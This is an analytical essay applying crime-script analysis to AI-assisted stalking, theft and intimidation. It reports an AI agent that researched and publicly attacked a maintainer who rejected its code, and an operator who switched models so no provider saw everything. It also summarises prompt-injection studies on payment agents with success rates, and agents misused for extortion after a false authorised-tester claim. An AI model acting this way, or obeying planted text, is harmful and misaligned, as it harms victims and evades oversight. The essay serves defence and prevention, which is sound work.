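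The researchers collected 1,183 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. They found 385 that asked for technical help with abuse by a partner, and chose 193 of these to cover every type and means of abuse on their list. Fifty-four of the 193 looked as if they might come from an abuser, for example because they asked for spyware. The researchers asked each chatbot every question once, without follow-up.

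All four chatbots could assist perpetrators, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that a perpetrator might have asked. Prakash and colleagues don't state how many questions this fraction is based on. They checked every GPT-4o answer by hand, but for each of the other three chatbots they checked a sample that included only six of these questions. If two-thirds means four out of six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent, even if the six were a random sample.

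The study was mainly about how well chatbots help victims, so the researchers wrote the text accompanying each question from a victim's point of view. Ruth and Aimee also answered without first asking the questions they normally ask about a user's situation. The result therefore doesn't show how a chatbot would respond to somebody who was open about stalking. Nobody tried to manipulate the chatbots, although the headline on the October article suggests otherwise. Most of the questions were ordinary ones that people post on forums.

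The general-purpose models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, which may refuse more of these questions or give better answers to the ones they accept. For the script, the study is evidence that chatbots gave useful advice about gaining access, though none of the four did anything to an account or a device.

### Chatbots that posed as a victim

Florence's case is stronger evidence, because it involves real victims and chatbots that strangers used. He created 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms over 16 years and targeted more than a dozen women he knew, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced* (2025). In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison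 that July.

Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence used one woman's name, picture and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms. A stranger who asked one of them where she lived could get her real address and an invitation to come over. The chatbots could only talk, so they weren't agents in the full sense, but they changed the script by letting Florence pose as the woman without being present. Each stranger who believed a chatbot might also become another person harassing her.

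It is hard to say how much the chatbots added to the harm. The woman received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers, but Florence had also posted her details on at least 15 websites, and the statement of facts doesn't link any message to a chatbot. The chatbots mostly saved him the work of answering people, since the same record shows he had already impersonated women without them. In 2017 he placed a sexual advertisement written as if the woman had posted it, and he had run fake profiles of other women for years before that.

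The platforms could quite easily have checked whether a chatbot character was giving out a private person's home address. Characters have hardly any honest reason to do this, so blocking it would inconvenience very few people. Fake profiles are harder to deal with because real people have profiles too, and the platform has to decide who is telling the truth. Twitter, the place manager in this case, had the power to remove an account that impersonated another of Florence's victims. It refused a request to do so, and the account was still publicly visible in February 2025.

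Most of Florence's victims were friends, relatives or acquaintances, so the case is better evidence about impersonation than about stalking by former partners. The same applies to the case of Joshua Stilman, who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he used AI to make sexual images of a woman and threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 followers unless she kept answering him. The images let him force contact that she could otherwise have ended by ignoring him.

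### Shared accounts and smart homes

In the year to March 2026, Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse received 967 referrals, up 78 per cent from 542 the year before (Today's Family Lawyer, *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals*). The charity's latest figures don't measure the number of stalkers, because they cover current as well as former partners, and 43 per cent of those referred reported economic abuse. Some of the rise may also come from more people knowing about the team.

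The team's accounts of individual methods are more useful for a script. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* describes abusers who manipulate smart light bulbs, install hidden cameras and covertly use smart assistants. Emma Pickering, who leads the team, told The Independent that most reports involve wearable health devices such as watches and rings, and that abusers also use smart locks and heating systems. It is a small inference that an agent could send the same commands, and keep sending them for months, because an agent can generally use any account its user can.

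The earlier suggestion to have the account holder confirm important changes assumes that the account holder is the guardian. In a shared smart home, the account holder may be the offender, and the safeguard would then protect him. If he set up the locks and the heating, he will receive the alert when somebody tries to remove him, and the victim may not even be able to see who has access.

Device makers could instead let anyone who lives with a device see who can control it, and let them end remote access without the account holder's consent, for example by pressing a button on the device. An abuser living in the home could also press the button to lock the victim out. But when the abuser is a former partner who has left, physical presence is a fairly good test of who should control the device, and a better one than whose email address is on the account.

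Chatbots also often miss this problem. Prakash and colleagues recorded 11 answers that recommended changing the passwords of accounts the couple shared, and 19 that recommended securing the home wifi network when the abuser lived there or had already installed spyware. This standard security advice assumes that the attacker is an outsider.

### Tracker alerts

Bluetooth trackers are small tags that people attach to keys and luggage. Nearby phones pick up the tag's signal and pass its position to the owner, so a tag hidden in somebody's car shows the tag's owner where that person goes. To counter this, phones alert the person carrying them when a tag keeps turning up nearby while away from its owner. Since May 2024, Apple and Google have supported a common standard, so iPhones and Android phones can both detect compatible tags made for either system.

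Designers of agent safeguards should copy several features of these alerts. The alerts don't require anyone to guess the owner's motives, and they don't stop anyone from using a tag. The person at risk gets the warning and decides what to do. The alerts would work just as well if an agent were reading the tag's position for its user, because they are triggered by the tag moving with the victim. An equivalent for personal searches might notify people when somebody repeatedly looks them up, though it would have to avoid exposing a victim who was checking on an abuser.

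Tracker alerts can come too late, because a phone needs time to detect the pattern and the offender may need to track only a single journey home. Borrowed keys and a relative's tag in a shared car cause false alarms, which may teach people to ignore the alerts. The standard covers only trackers that follow it, and a former partner may not need a tag at all if the couple still share a phone plan. So the absence of an alert doesn't mean that nobody is tracking the victim.

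Victims who suspect a tracker but get no alert may look for another way to find it. The chatbots in the study gave poor advice on this. All four recommended radio-frequency detectors, in a total of 11 answers, and each recommended a detection app once, although Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that both methods are largely ineffective.

Counting alerts would not show how much stalking the alerts prevent. The count would include false alarms from borrowed keys and leave out would-be stalkers who decided against using a tag. It might also fall because stalkers had switched to another kind of tracker.

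### Reports to the police

In Zhou's case the safeguard was OpenAI's review of his conversations. An automated check flagged his messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office about six days before his arrest on 29 May 2026. Officers visited his former girlfriend to make sure she was safe, and compared the messages with screenshots she had kept of his texts to her. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction on his record.

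The report was valuable partly because, as he had told ChatGPT, his former girlfriend didn't know about these threats. No one can know whether the report prevented a killing. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reported that he claimed to have bought several guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. The police received only his side of the conversations, so the record doesn't show whether ChatGPT encouraged him, tried to calm him down or did neither.

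The reviewers also depended on how much the offender disclosed. For weeks he told OpenAI's product what he intended to do. The stalking itself happened through phone calls and texts, which OpenAI couldn't see. An offender who used an agent only to look things up would have given the reviewers far less to read.

A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the same kind of review failed. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that the plaintiff, known as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her former boyfriend, who had turned to it after they separated in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that OpenAI flagged his account for weapons-related activity and closed it, but that its human safety team reviewed and restored it the next day. She also alleges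 that she reported him, and that OpenAI called her report extremely serious but took no further action. The police eventually arrested him.

These are allegations, but unlike Zhou's case, they suggest that a stalker's target often has more information than any monitor and is usually not the company's customer. A provider therefore needs a way for people outside the service to report a user, and someone responsible for answering those reports who can suspend an account while checking them. It would also attract malicious reports, including from abusers who want to cut off a victim's access to help, so a report alone shouldn't close an account permanently.

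### When a safeguard endangers the victim

Victims and stalkers ask the same questions, such as how spyware gets onto a phone, who can see a shared calendar and whether a tracker is detectable. Parental control apps are a particular problem because they can do much the same as spyware and differ mainly in who has consented. A model that refused all such questions would hinder some stalkers, though they have other sources, and would leave victims without help they may not find elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology-enabled abuse.

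Many people might need this help. EconoTimes' *ONS Estimates 4.7 Million Experienced Domestic Abuse in England and Wales* reports the Office for National Statistics' estimate for the year to March 2026. That figure covers far more than stalking.

The earlier false-alarm calculation assumed that only one request in 10,000 was abusive, but the proportion is surely much higher among questions about spying on a partner's phone. In the study's sample it may have been as high as 28 per cent, although the researchers didn't choose the sample to represent all such questions. A check limited to this topic would therefore raise fewer false alarms for each stalker it caught. Each false alarm would do more damage, though, because the person turned away might be in danger.

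It makes more sense to distinguish between uses than between users. A model can explain how to find and remove spyware while declining to help anyone install it secretly. This doesn't settle every case, since instructions for ending someone's access to an account could help either the victim or the stalker lock the other out. But it means the model seldom has to decide whether the person asking is lying.

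Even well-intended advice from a chatbot can put a victim in danger. Experts working with Prakash's team judged 268 chatbot answers to victims' questions and found 86 per cent inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54 per cent for GPT-4o to 74 per cent for Aimee. In 80 instances, a chatbot did not warn that making changes might lead the abuser to escalate. When 114 survivors rated a selection of the answers, fear of retaliation came up 72 times. One said that getting her own phone plan would be difficult when her spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted it.

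Automatic safeguards can create the same danger. A service that locks the stalker out as soon as it detects suspicious access may provoke him, and may also destroy evidence that the victim could have taken to the police. Notifying everyone on a shared account that one member has been reading about domestic abuse would be worse. For this track, a safeguard should usually warn the victim privately and let them choose when to act, ideally after talking to somebody at a support service. An explicit threat to kill is an exception, because waiting could be fatal.

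Reporting users to the police has its own risks. Victims sometimes write furious things about the people who hurt them, and a reviewer who reads only a few lines may mistake a frightened person for a violent one. Reviewers need to read enough of the conversation to tell the difference, which gives users less privacy.

### Why the method changes

Suppose a lock cuts a burglar's chance of success at one house from 80 per cent to 20. If the house next door is just as valuable and has no lock, he can get back to 80 per cent by going there instead. A man fixated on his former girlfriend can't switch targets in this way, because he gains nothing by harassing someone else. If a safeguard cuts his chance of reaching her by text to 20 per cent, and another method would work 40 per cent of the time, he will use that method or give up.

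The offender's aim makes tactical displacement more likely here than a change of victim. The cases only illustrate this argument. Zhou switched to new numbers when his former girlfriend blocked him. Florence pursued one woman for about ten years through advertisements, fake accounts, altered photographs and finally chatbots, though he may have added methods simply because they became available.

Stalkers sometimes target more than one person. Florence had several victims at the same time, and Zhou's threats spread to his former girlfriend's family. CBS News' *New York man sentenced to 5 years probation for cyberstalking 6 people* reports that Richard Roe pleaded guilty to making harassing phone calls in a case that began with a woman he had dated. If a safeguard protects only the former partner, the offender may turn to relatives or colleagues to reach or hurt that partner. Letting victims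 extend a block to a few named people would help.

The worst substitute for online messages is a visit in person. Prakash and colleagues, two of whom work directly with survivors, warn that abusers may escalate when they lose access. If an online safeguard led an offender to make one visit instead of sending fifty messages, it would look successful to the company that ran it. One precaution is to make the safeguard hard for the offender to notice. Messages from a blocked sender could go to a folder that a trusted person checks, so that the victim doesn't have to read them but someone still sees any threats.

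There is also a strong case for restraining the offender, since he can keep changing his method. Zhou's sentence included two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. This monitoring can show where he goes, regardless of how he found the address.

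## Theft worked through

Unlike a stalker, who pursues one person, a joyrider will take almost any car he can start, so protecting one car may not stop him. The classic crime script for this offence covers much more than getting into the car. Cornish built his car theft scripts partly from a Home Office study of car thieves. The table below condenses a version for joyriding from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end*.

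| Stage | What the joyrider does | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets tools, picks a companion | Controls on the sale of equipment such as duplicate keys |
| Entering the setting | Goes into a car park | Barriers, attendants, few entrances |
| Enabling conditions | Waits without attracting notice | Cameras, regular patrols |
| Selecting a target | Passes over cars with alarms | Visible protection on tempting cars |
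| Completing the theft | Gets in and starts the car | Immobiliser, alarm that alerts security staff, clearer view of the car park |
| Exiting the setting | Drives out | Attendants, exit barriers |
| Aftermath | Drives around, then abandons or burns the car | Tracking system, vehicle curfew scheme, surveillance of dumping sites |

A better lock acts mainly at one of these seven stages and protects one car, while an attendant at the exit protects every car in the car park, including those with poor locks. Some responses work after the car has gone. A tracking system can't prevent the theft, but it can cut short the drive, which is the joyrider's whole reward.

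Cornish wanted researchers to study the cumulative effect of "in-depth" prevention, his term for using measures at several points. He also noticed that the criminal law covers separate steps, with offences such as conspiracy and going equipped to steal. But he accepted that keeping people out of a setting or strengthening the target is often enough, and that designers have done this without detailed scripts. The table gives a designer more options, but no figures on how well any of them works.

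An AI agent would help very little with joyriding, because most of the steps are physical and the reward is the driving itself. It could help a thief who wants money much more.

### When the agent belongs to the victim

Suppose somebody lets an AI agent shop with their saved card. A thief who can influence what the agent reads may get it to pay the wrong person without learning the card number or a password. The agent uses the victim's account with the victim's permission, so a check on who is paying would correctly identify the victim and fail to stop the theft. Closing the account in response would mean the agent's developer was punishing the victim.

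This is a different track from theft with an agent that the thief controls. The table below is a draft script for it.

| Step | What the victim's agent adds | Nearest substitute | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Comes across the thief's text by itself | Fraudulent messages sent to many people | Removal of planted text | Live web pages, but no known theft of money |
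| Gaining influence over the agent | Reads strangers' text while running an errand | Deceiving the victim directly | No more access than the errand requires | Tests with simulated shops, one real theft of access keys |
| Authorising a transfer or purchase | Genuine access to the victim's money | Stolen card details | Spending limits, payee confirmation | Safeguards checked against simulated purchases |
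| Taking delivery | Enters an address | Goods that need no delivery | Confirmation of new addresses | Analogy |
| Converting the goods or money | Nothing | The thief or an accomplice sells or withdraws | Delayed settlement, checks on sellers | Analogy |
| Covering traces | May control the inbox that receives the alerts | Taking over the inbox | Alerts and logs the agent can't alter, reversible payments | Analogy |

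The victim's agent matters most in the third step, where the thief uses the agent's access to the money instead of a stolen card. After that, the thief faces the same problems as any other thief, so older safeguards may still work.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents pay on people's behalf. It produces signed records of what the user authorised, and the shop and the payment companies can check that nobody has altered them. But the agent reads product descriptions and other outside text before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) explained that text planted there can change the agent's choice while leaving the signatures valid.

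In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to the current version of AP2. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it, and demonstrated all eight. No complete public deployment was available, so they used a test system they had built themselves. Their results therefore show what could happen and don't document actual thefts.

Standards bodies are still working on the problem. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords, announced a working group on agent authentication and began developing specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and a related Mastercard framework. One aim is to let a service verify that an agent acts for its user, which would stop impostors. The Alliance's plan to let users limit what an agent may buy is more relevant to this track,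 where the agent is genuine.

### What a product description can do

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested AP2's sample shopping agent with honest fictional users and a dishonest merchant (*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, 2026). The merchant could influence the agent only through the text of its listings. The three main attacks had different aims.

| What the planted text aimed to do | Success rate | Attempts |
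|---|---|---|
| Make the agent fetch another user's payment details | 90% | 50 |
| Make the agent change the shopping cart | 56% | 50 |
| Steer the agent to a dearer product with a false claim | 73% | 90 |

The first two attacks used instructions, whose wording Louck and colleagues refined over three rounds. The first attack's success rate rose from 32 to 60 to 90 per cent. The final figures therefore reflect a persistent attacker who learns from failures, which seems fair for a thief who can try as often as he likes. The models were from Google's cheap Flash-Lite line, and the third attack used a newer model than the first two.

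The third attack gave the agent a false reason to prefer the more expensive product, without any instructions, and the agent drew the conclusion itself. This falls somewhere between hidden instructions and deception. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23 to 73 per cent. It also worked on GPT-5.5 in 41 per cent of attempts, but on Claude Opus 5 in only 1 per cent. Opus 5 sometimes checked the claim with the merchant or suggested a different product. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting the attack, so a shop or bank can't assume that an expensive agent is safe.

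Louck and colleagues also tried false claims of this kind on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the text all eight times a user pasted it into the chat, but followed it all 12 times it read the same text on a web page. It never chose the more expensive product when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Filtering users' messages therefore won't protect them from false claims in the material their agents read.

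Steering a buyer to a more expensive product at its listed price isn't theft, since the buyer still receives something, and human salespeople have always done it. Redirecting the payment to another account is much closer to theft. Louck and colleagues also tested this on 27 models, along with inflated prices and unrequested extras. Nearly every model let these changes into the cart, and only Claude Opus 5 pointed them out to the user.

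### Planted text outside the laboratory

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) reports that some websites already contain prompts aimed at AI systems, and describes growing tension between the sites and the automated systems that read them. Google searched stored copies of public web pages for such prompts and found that most matches were harmless, often because the page was about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that the rest were largely pranks and attempts to manipulate search results or keep agents away, though some were malicious.

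According to daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*, a summary of Google's findings, detections of malicious planted text rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were unsophisticated. This figure does not show how many thefts occurred. The search began with well-known phrases, so it would probably have missed a plain false claim like the one in the third attack. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that other researchers found at least one page with complete payment details for agents to act on, but there is no sign that any agent paid.

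The best documented theft by this route involved access keys rather than money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated test environment. The instructions caused the environment to expose the keys the company used to pay for AI models from several providers. The criminal used those keys to continue the attacks, then tried similar techniques on about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days.

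Those keys were loot, but they also hid the thief's identity because the activity appeared to come from their rightful owner. An identity check would also have identified the wrong person here.

### Limits that the user sets in advance

According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, preventing hidden instructions from influencing agents is currently infeasible, so developers must treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol allows limits on whom an agent may pay and how much, rather than relying on the model to resist such instructions.

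Louck and colleagues applied these limits to the results of their simulated purchases. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments. A price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices, in which a product listed at $349 cost $401.35 at payment. The ceiling had to be tight, because a $500 limit would have allowed the inflated price. The price ceiling also missed all 597 unrequested extras, because the total had not changed. Comparing the cart with a saved copy of the listing caught those.

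These results are expected, because a payment to an unlisted account will always fail a check against the list. Whether anyone fills in the limits matters more. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations, so a developer who started from that sample and left the limits empty would have a safeguard that blocked nothing.

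Payee lists work well for rent and regular bills but less well for shopping, because people often use an agent when they don't know where to buy something. Louck and colleagues propose paying only the merchant that displayed the chosen product, which needs no list in advance. To stop the attack that fetched another user's payment details, they propose that the wallet use the login to determine whose details to use, so that the agent can't name anyone else. They acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the wallet would also prevent that leak.

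The false claim about a more expensive product got past every check of this kind. In all 68 successful cases the researchers examined, the cart matched the listing exactly. They therefore added a rule that the user must confirm any product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The rule flagged all 68 cases, but this was almost guaranteed because the attack always promoted a more expensive product. The result doesn't show whether users would have read the confirmation request and declined.

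The rule also interrupted legitimate purchases. Among 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it triggered a confirmation request for all 16 without a budget and none of the eight with one. So it makes sense for an agent to ask for a budget at the start, when the user is paying attention.

The confirmation has to reach the user through something other than the agent, because the agent could misdescribe the purchase. Aviv and colleagues assume that no language model runs the consent screen. That screen should show the payee, the total and any new delivery address. When the user will be away, they have to approve the limits beforehand, and the agent drafts those limits. A user who doesn't read them may approve a draft that a thief has already influenced.

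### Delivery, delay and reversal

Louck and colleagues did not test delivery checks, delayed settlement or reversible payments, and evidence on how well these work with agents is missing. The argument for using them is an analogy with other payments.

A delivery check is useful because the thief has to collect the goods somewhere. The shop could ask the account holder to confirm any new address before it sends a parcel. This would be a small inconvenience for people who send presents, since they would confirm each address only once. The check doesn't protect gift cards and other goods that arrive as a code, so a shop should treat those more like cash.

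Spending limits and delays protect different people. Suppose that planted text reaches 1,000 agents, that 5 per cent of them obey it, and that each has a limit of $200. No victim loses more than $200, but the thief takes $10,000. (These figures are invented.) Now suppose that the bank holds payments to a new recipient for three days, that each victim has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the payment in that time, and that one report is enough for the bank to freeze the recipient's account. With 50 victims, the chance of at least one report is

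1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 per cent

With a single victim it is only 5 per cent, so a delay works much better against a thief who steals a little from many people than against one who steals once.

The calculation assumes that victims notice independently and that all the money goes to one account. If the thief divided it among five accounts with ten victims each, the chance of a report about any one account would fall to 40 per cent. Identity checks do help here, as long as banks apply them to the people who receive money. The delay would also make honest new sellers wait three days for their first payments.

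Reversing a payment hurts the thief only if the thief received the money. If the thief used the victim's agent to buy a laptop from an honest shop, the reversal takes the money from the shop and the thief keeps the laptop. Shops would then have a strong reason to check delivery addresses themselves. Some customers who regret a purchase would also blame their agent to get the payment reversed.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists what the parties to these disputes need to establish, including what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within it. In this track, accurate answers to those questions could count against the victim, because the signed records may show a valid purchase within the agreed limits. Only a copy of what the agent read would show that somebody had misled it. The agent's operator should keep that copy where the agent can't alter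 it, at least until the dispute period has ended.

### Stealing data for ransom

In the main documented case of data theft with a deployed agent, the offender was the agent's user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded sums of $75,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more.

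The agent took part in nearly every step. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and collected passwords. It wrote malicious programs and disguised them to evade security software. Once inside, it copied records and sorted them by value, then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It wrote the ransom notes, with deadlines and threats tailored to each victim.

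The criminal supplied the aim and a file of standing instructions. The file contained preferred methods, priorities for choosing targets, and a false claim that the criminal was an authorised security tester, so the criminal recruited the agent partly by deception. The agent still made important decisions, such as which data to take. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid, so it is unclear how the criminal would have collected the money.

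Backups, the usual remedy when criminals lock an organisation's files, would not have helped because the offender threatened to publish the files. Holding less data would have reduced the offender's reward. Anthropic closed the accounts involved, started work on new ways to detect such activity and shared technical details with partners. Unlike in the earlier track, closing the account hinders the offender, at least until he finds another account.

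By 2026, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had taken a victim's AI access key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic also found that these thefts had become very fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a review the next morning would have been too late to stop them.

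Across the 2026 cases, people still largely chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money themselves. Anthropic attributes this to how much those decisions matter to the offenders, not to any inability of the models. People may not keep these roles, but for now the late steps are a good place for safeguards because they still involve a person who can fear arrest. Police and payment companies can watch the markets for stolen data and the accounts that receive ransoms, similar to the safeguard in the car script of watching the places where joyriders dump cars.

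### Burglary and other physical theft

Anthropic's 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, and none is burglary or any other physical theft. This is only weak evidence that burglars don't use agents, because the company chose its most notable and novel cases, and a burglar's questions about a street or a family's holiday would look innocent. The simulated thefts described earlier don't provide the missing evidence either, because the models had obedient accomplices.

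An agent could plausibly help a burglar learn when a house is empty or sell stolen goods. The nearest real case, from the same report, is an espionage group that used AI in its operations and gained access to live video from victims' cameras. A burglar might want such video too, but the group was spying and nobody broke into a house. An analyst writing a burglary script should therefore mark both steps as analogies.

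The police could start collecting better evidence with little extra effort. When they examine a burglary suspect's phone, they could record whether it contains an agent's logs and whether the victim's address appears in them.

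## Intimidation worked through

Intimidation means making somebody fear a consequence so that they do what the offender wants, such as withdrawing a complaint or leaving a flat. Unlike a stalker, who may want contact for its own sake, an intimidator wants a result. The victim therefore has to learn what the offender is demanding, and no other step can replace this one. The demand also helps investigators identify the offender, since few people gain when one particular complaint is withdrawn.

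The draft script below covers the coercion of one named person. Demanding money after a data theft is a separate track, because the thief already holds the material.

| Step | An offender working by hand | An offender with an agent | Evidence for the agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a pressure point | Usually has to know the victim, or ask someone who does | Can read everything public about the victim and guess what they would protect | One deployed agent, direction uncertain |
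| Collecting material | Hours of reading for each victim | Much faster, but with invented details | The same case |
| Composing the threat | A recognisable style that may give the writer away | Fresh wording each time | The same case, for an attack rather than an explicit threat |
| Delivering it | Own accounts, or a visit | Messages and posts at any hour, visits only through a hired person | The same case for posts, analogy for visits |
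| Showing ability to carry it out | Going near the victim, at the risk of arrest | Publishing something at once, or paying a stranger to turn up | The same case for publishing, analogy for strangers |
| Following up | Stops when the offender gets tired or frightened | Continues for as long as the agent runs | Analogy |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an offender needs three hours to research someone and write a convincing threat, and that one threat in fifty works. With 15 hours a week, the offender can threaten five people and will succeed about once every ten weeks. An agent that threatened 500 people a week would succeed about ten times. But threatening more people only helps an offender who doesn't mind which of them gives in. Against a single witness, an agent mainly adds persistence. It can answer every reply, and it can write as several people, as the agent in the AI Security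 Institute's test did when it pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code.

The agent is weakest at showing that it can carry out the threat. Threats take almost no effort to send, and the more of them people get from machines, the less reason they have to believe any one of them. An offender then needs more than a message, such as proof that somebody is willing to come to the victim's door.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

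In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent's account, MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change meant to make the library faster. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Shambaugh closed the request and that the account replied with a link to a blog post criticising him.

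Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib requires human involvement in new code contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent making the change. The agent accused him of gatekeeping in a post of about 1,100 words. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* records that the agent had researched him first and that he disputed some of the agent's claims.

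In the script's terms, the pressure point was Shambaugh's reputation, and the agent delivered the attack in public as well as to him. He thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The agent attacked him in the post but didn't threaten anything worse, so the case is evidence for the script's earlier steps but not for a follow-up campaign. The agent later published an apology.

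The agent didn't get its code accepted. But Shambaugh estimated, without counting systematically, that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica also spread false material by covering the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he was able to spend hours that same day drafting a reply. He also recognised the author as an AI agent, so he didn't mistake it for "an obsessive human who might wish me physical harm". Someone who couldn't tell would have had more reason to be afraid. That is an argument for labelling automated messages, although a label would falsely reassure people if a human was directing the agent.

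### Who directed it

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later and described the agent as a kind of social experiment in contributing to scientific software. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator gave the agent very little guidance, usually told it to answer people without asking first, and didn't read the attack before it appeared. After the bad reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for those six days.

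The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. Whatever the motive, a model provider that wanted to act as a handler would have seen only fragments. This problem was only a prediction in the earlier scripts, and this case is a real example of it.

The statement included the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be obnoxious. It contained no instructions to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

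Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which is good evidence that software wrote and posted it. A human could still have told the agent to do so, since one short message would have been enough. The activity record shows only what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, not what its operator told it. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not", and Shambaugh read the statement as a denial.

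He puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was posing as an agent at 5 per cent. These are careful estimates, but they come from one person, who was the victim of the attack. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a reason for caution, reporting that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents, contained a lot of human activity passing as AI behaviour.

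A designer needs to know whether the operator ordered the attack, because the two cases call for different safeguards. Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think because either possibility is bad, which is true for the victim. If the operator ordered the attack, the operator is the offender, and deterrence or a refusal by the model might have stopped it. If nobody ordered it, the best safeguard would have been a rule that the agent couldn't publish anything about a named person without approval. That rule wouldn't have stopped an operator who wanted the attack, because the operator would have approved it.

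He offers no measurement to support his prediction that one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people, and nobody seems to have a good count of such attacks. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation.

### Hiring somebody to turn up

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, was built for agents to hire humans. An agent can connect to it directly, search for workers by skill and location, post a paid task and receive the results. An agent could also hire people through ordinary freelance sites if a user gave it an account and a way to pay.

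An agent posted a listing for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. David was apparently the agent's own user, so this was a joke or a demonstration. But suppose David were a witness who had spent the week receiving anonymous messages about his testimony. A stranger who greeted him by name and handed him a drink would frighten him badly, while the stranger would think it was an odd but easy way to earn money. The threat would come from the messages and the visit together, and the worker would know only about the visit.

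*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) and *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) both measure what people and agents advertise on RentAHuman.

| | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the listings | 20 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 (one from another site) |
| Link to software or agents | 99 posted through software channels | 72 labelled as from an agent or bot |
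| Physical work | 8.3% didn't allow remote work | 48.5% asked for action in the physical world |

The last row doesn't show that physical tasks became more common, because the February figure comes from a field that the poster filled in, while the May figure comes from people reading each listing in full. Neither study shows how many tasks an agent controlled, since a person can post through a software channel and an agent can use the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 listings at a median interval of 28 seconds, but they couldn't rule out that a human controlled it.

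Physical action appeared in 75 per cent of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot and in 45 per cent of those labelled human. YeckehZaare doesn't regard this as a confirmed difference, because the agent listings came from only 20 displayed names and research fieldwork made up a large share of those listings.

These listings also show only what people were willing to request, not whether anyone did it. Over half of the 779 had been cancelled by the time of the study, and in February workers had filled only a tiny share of the advertised places.

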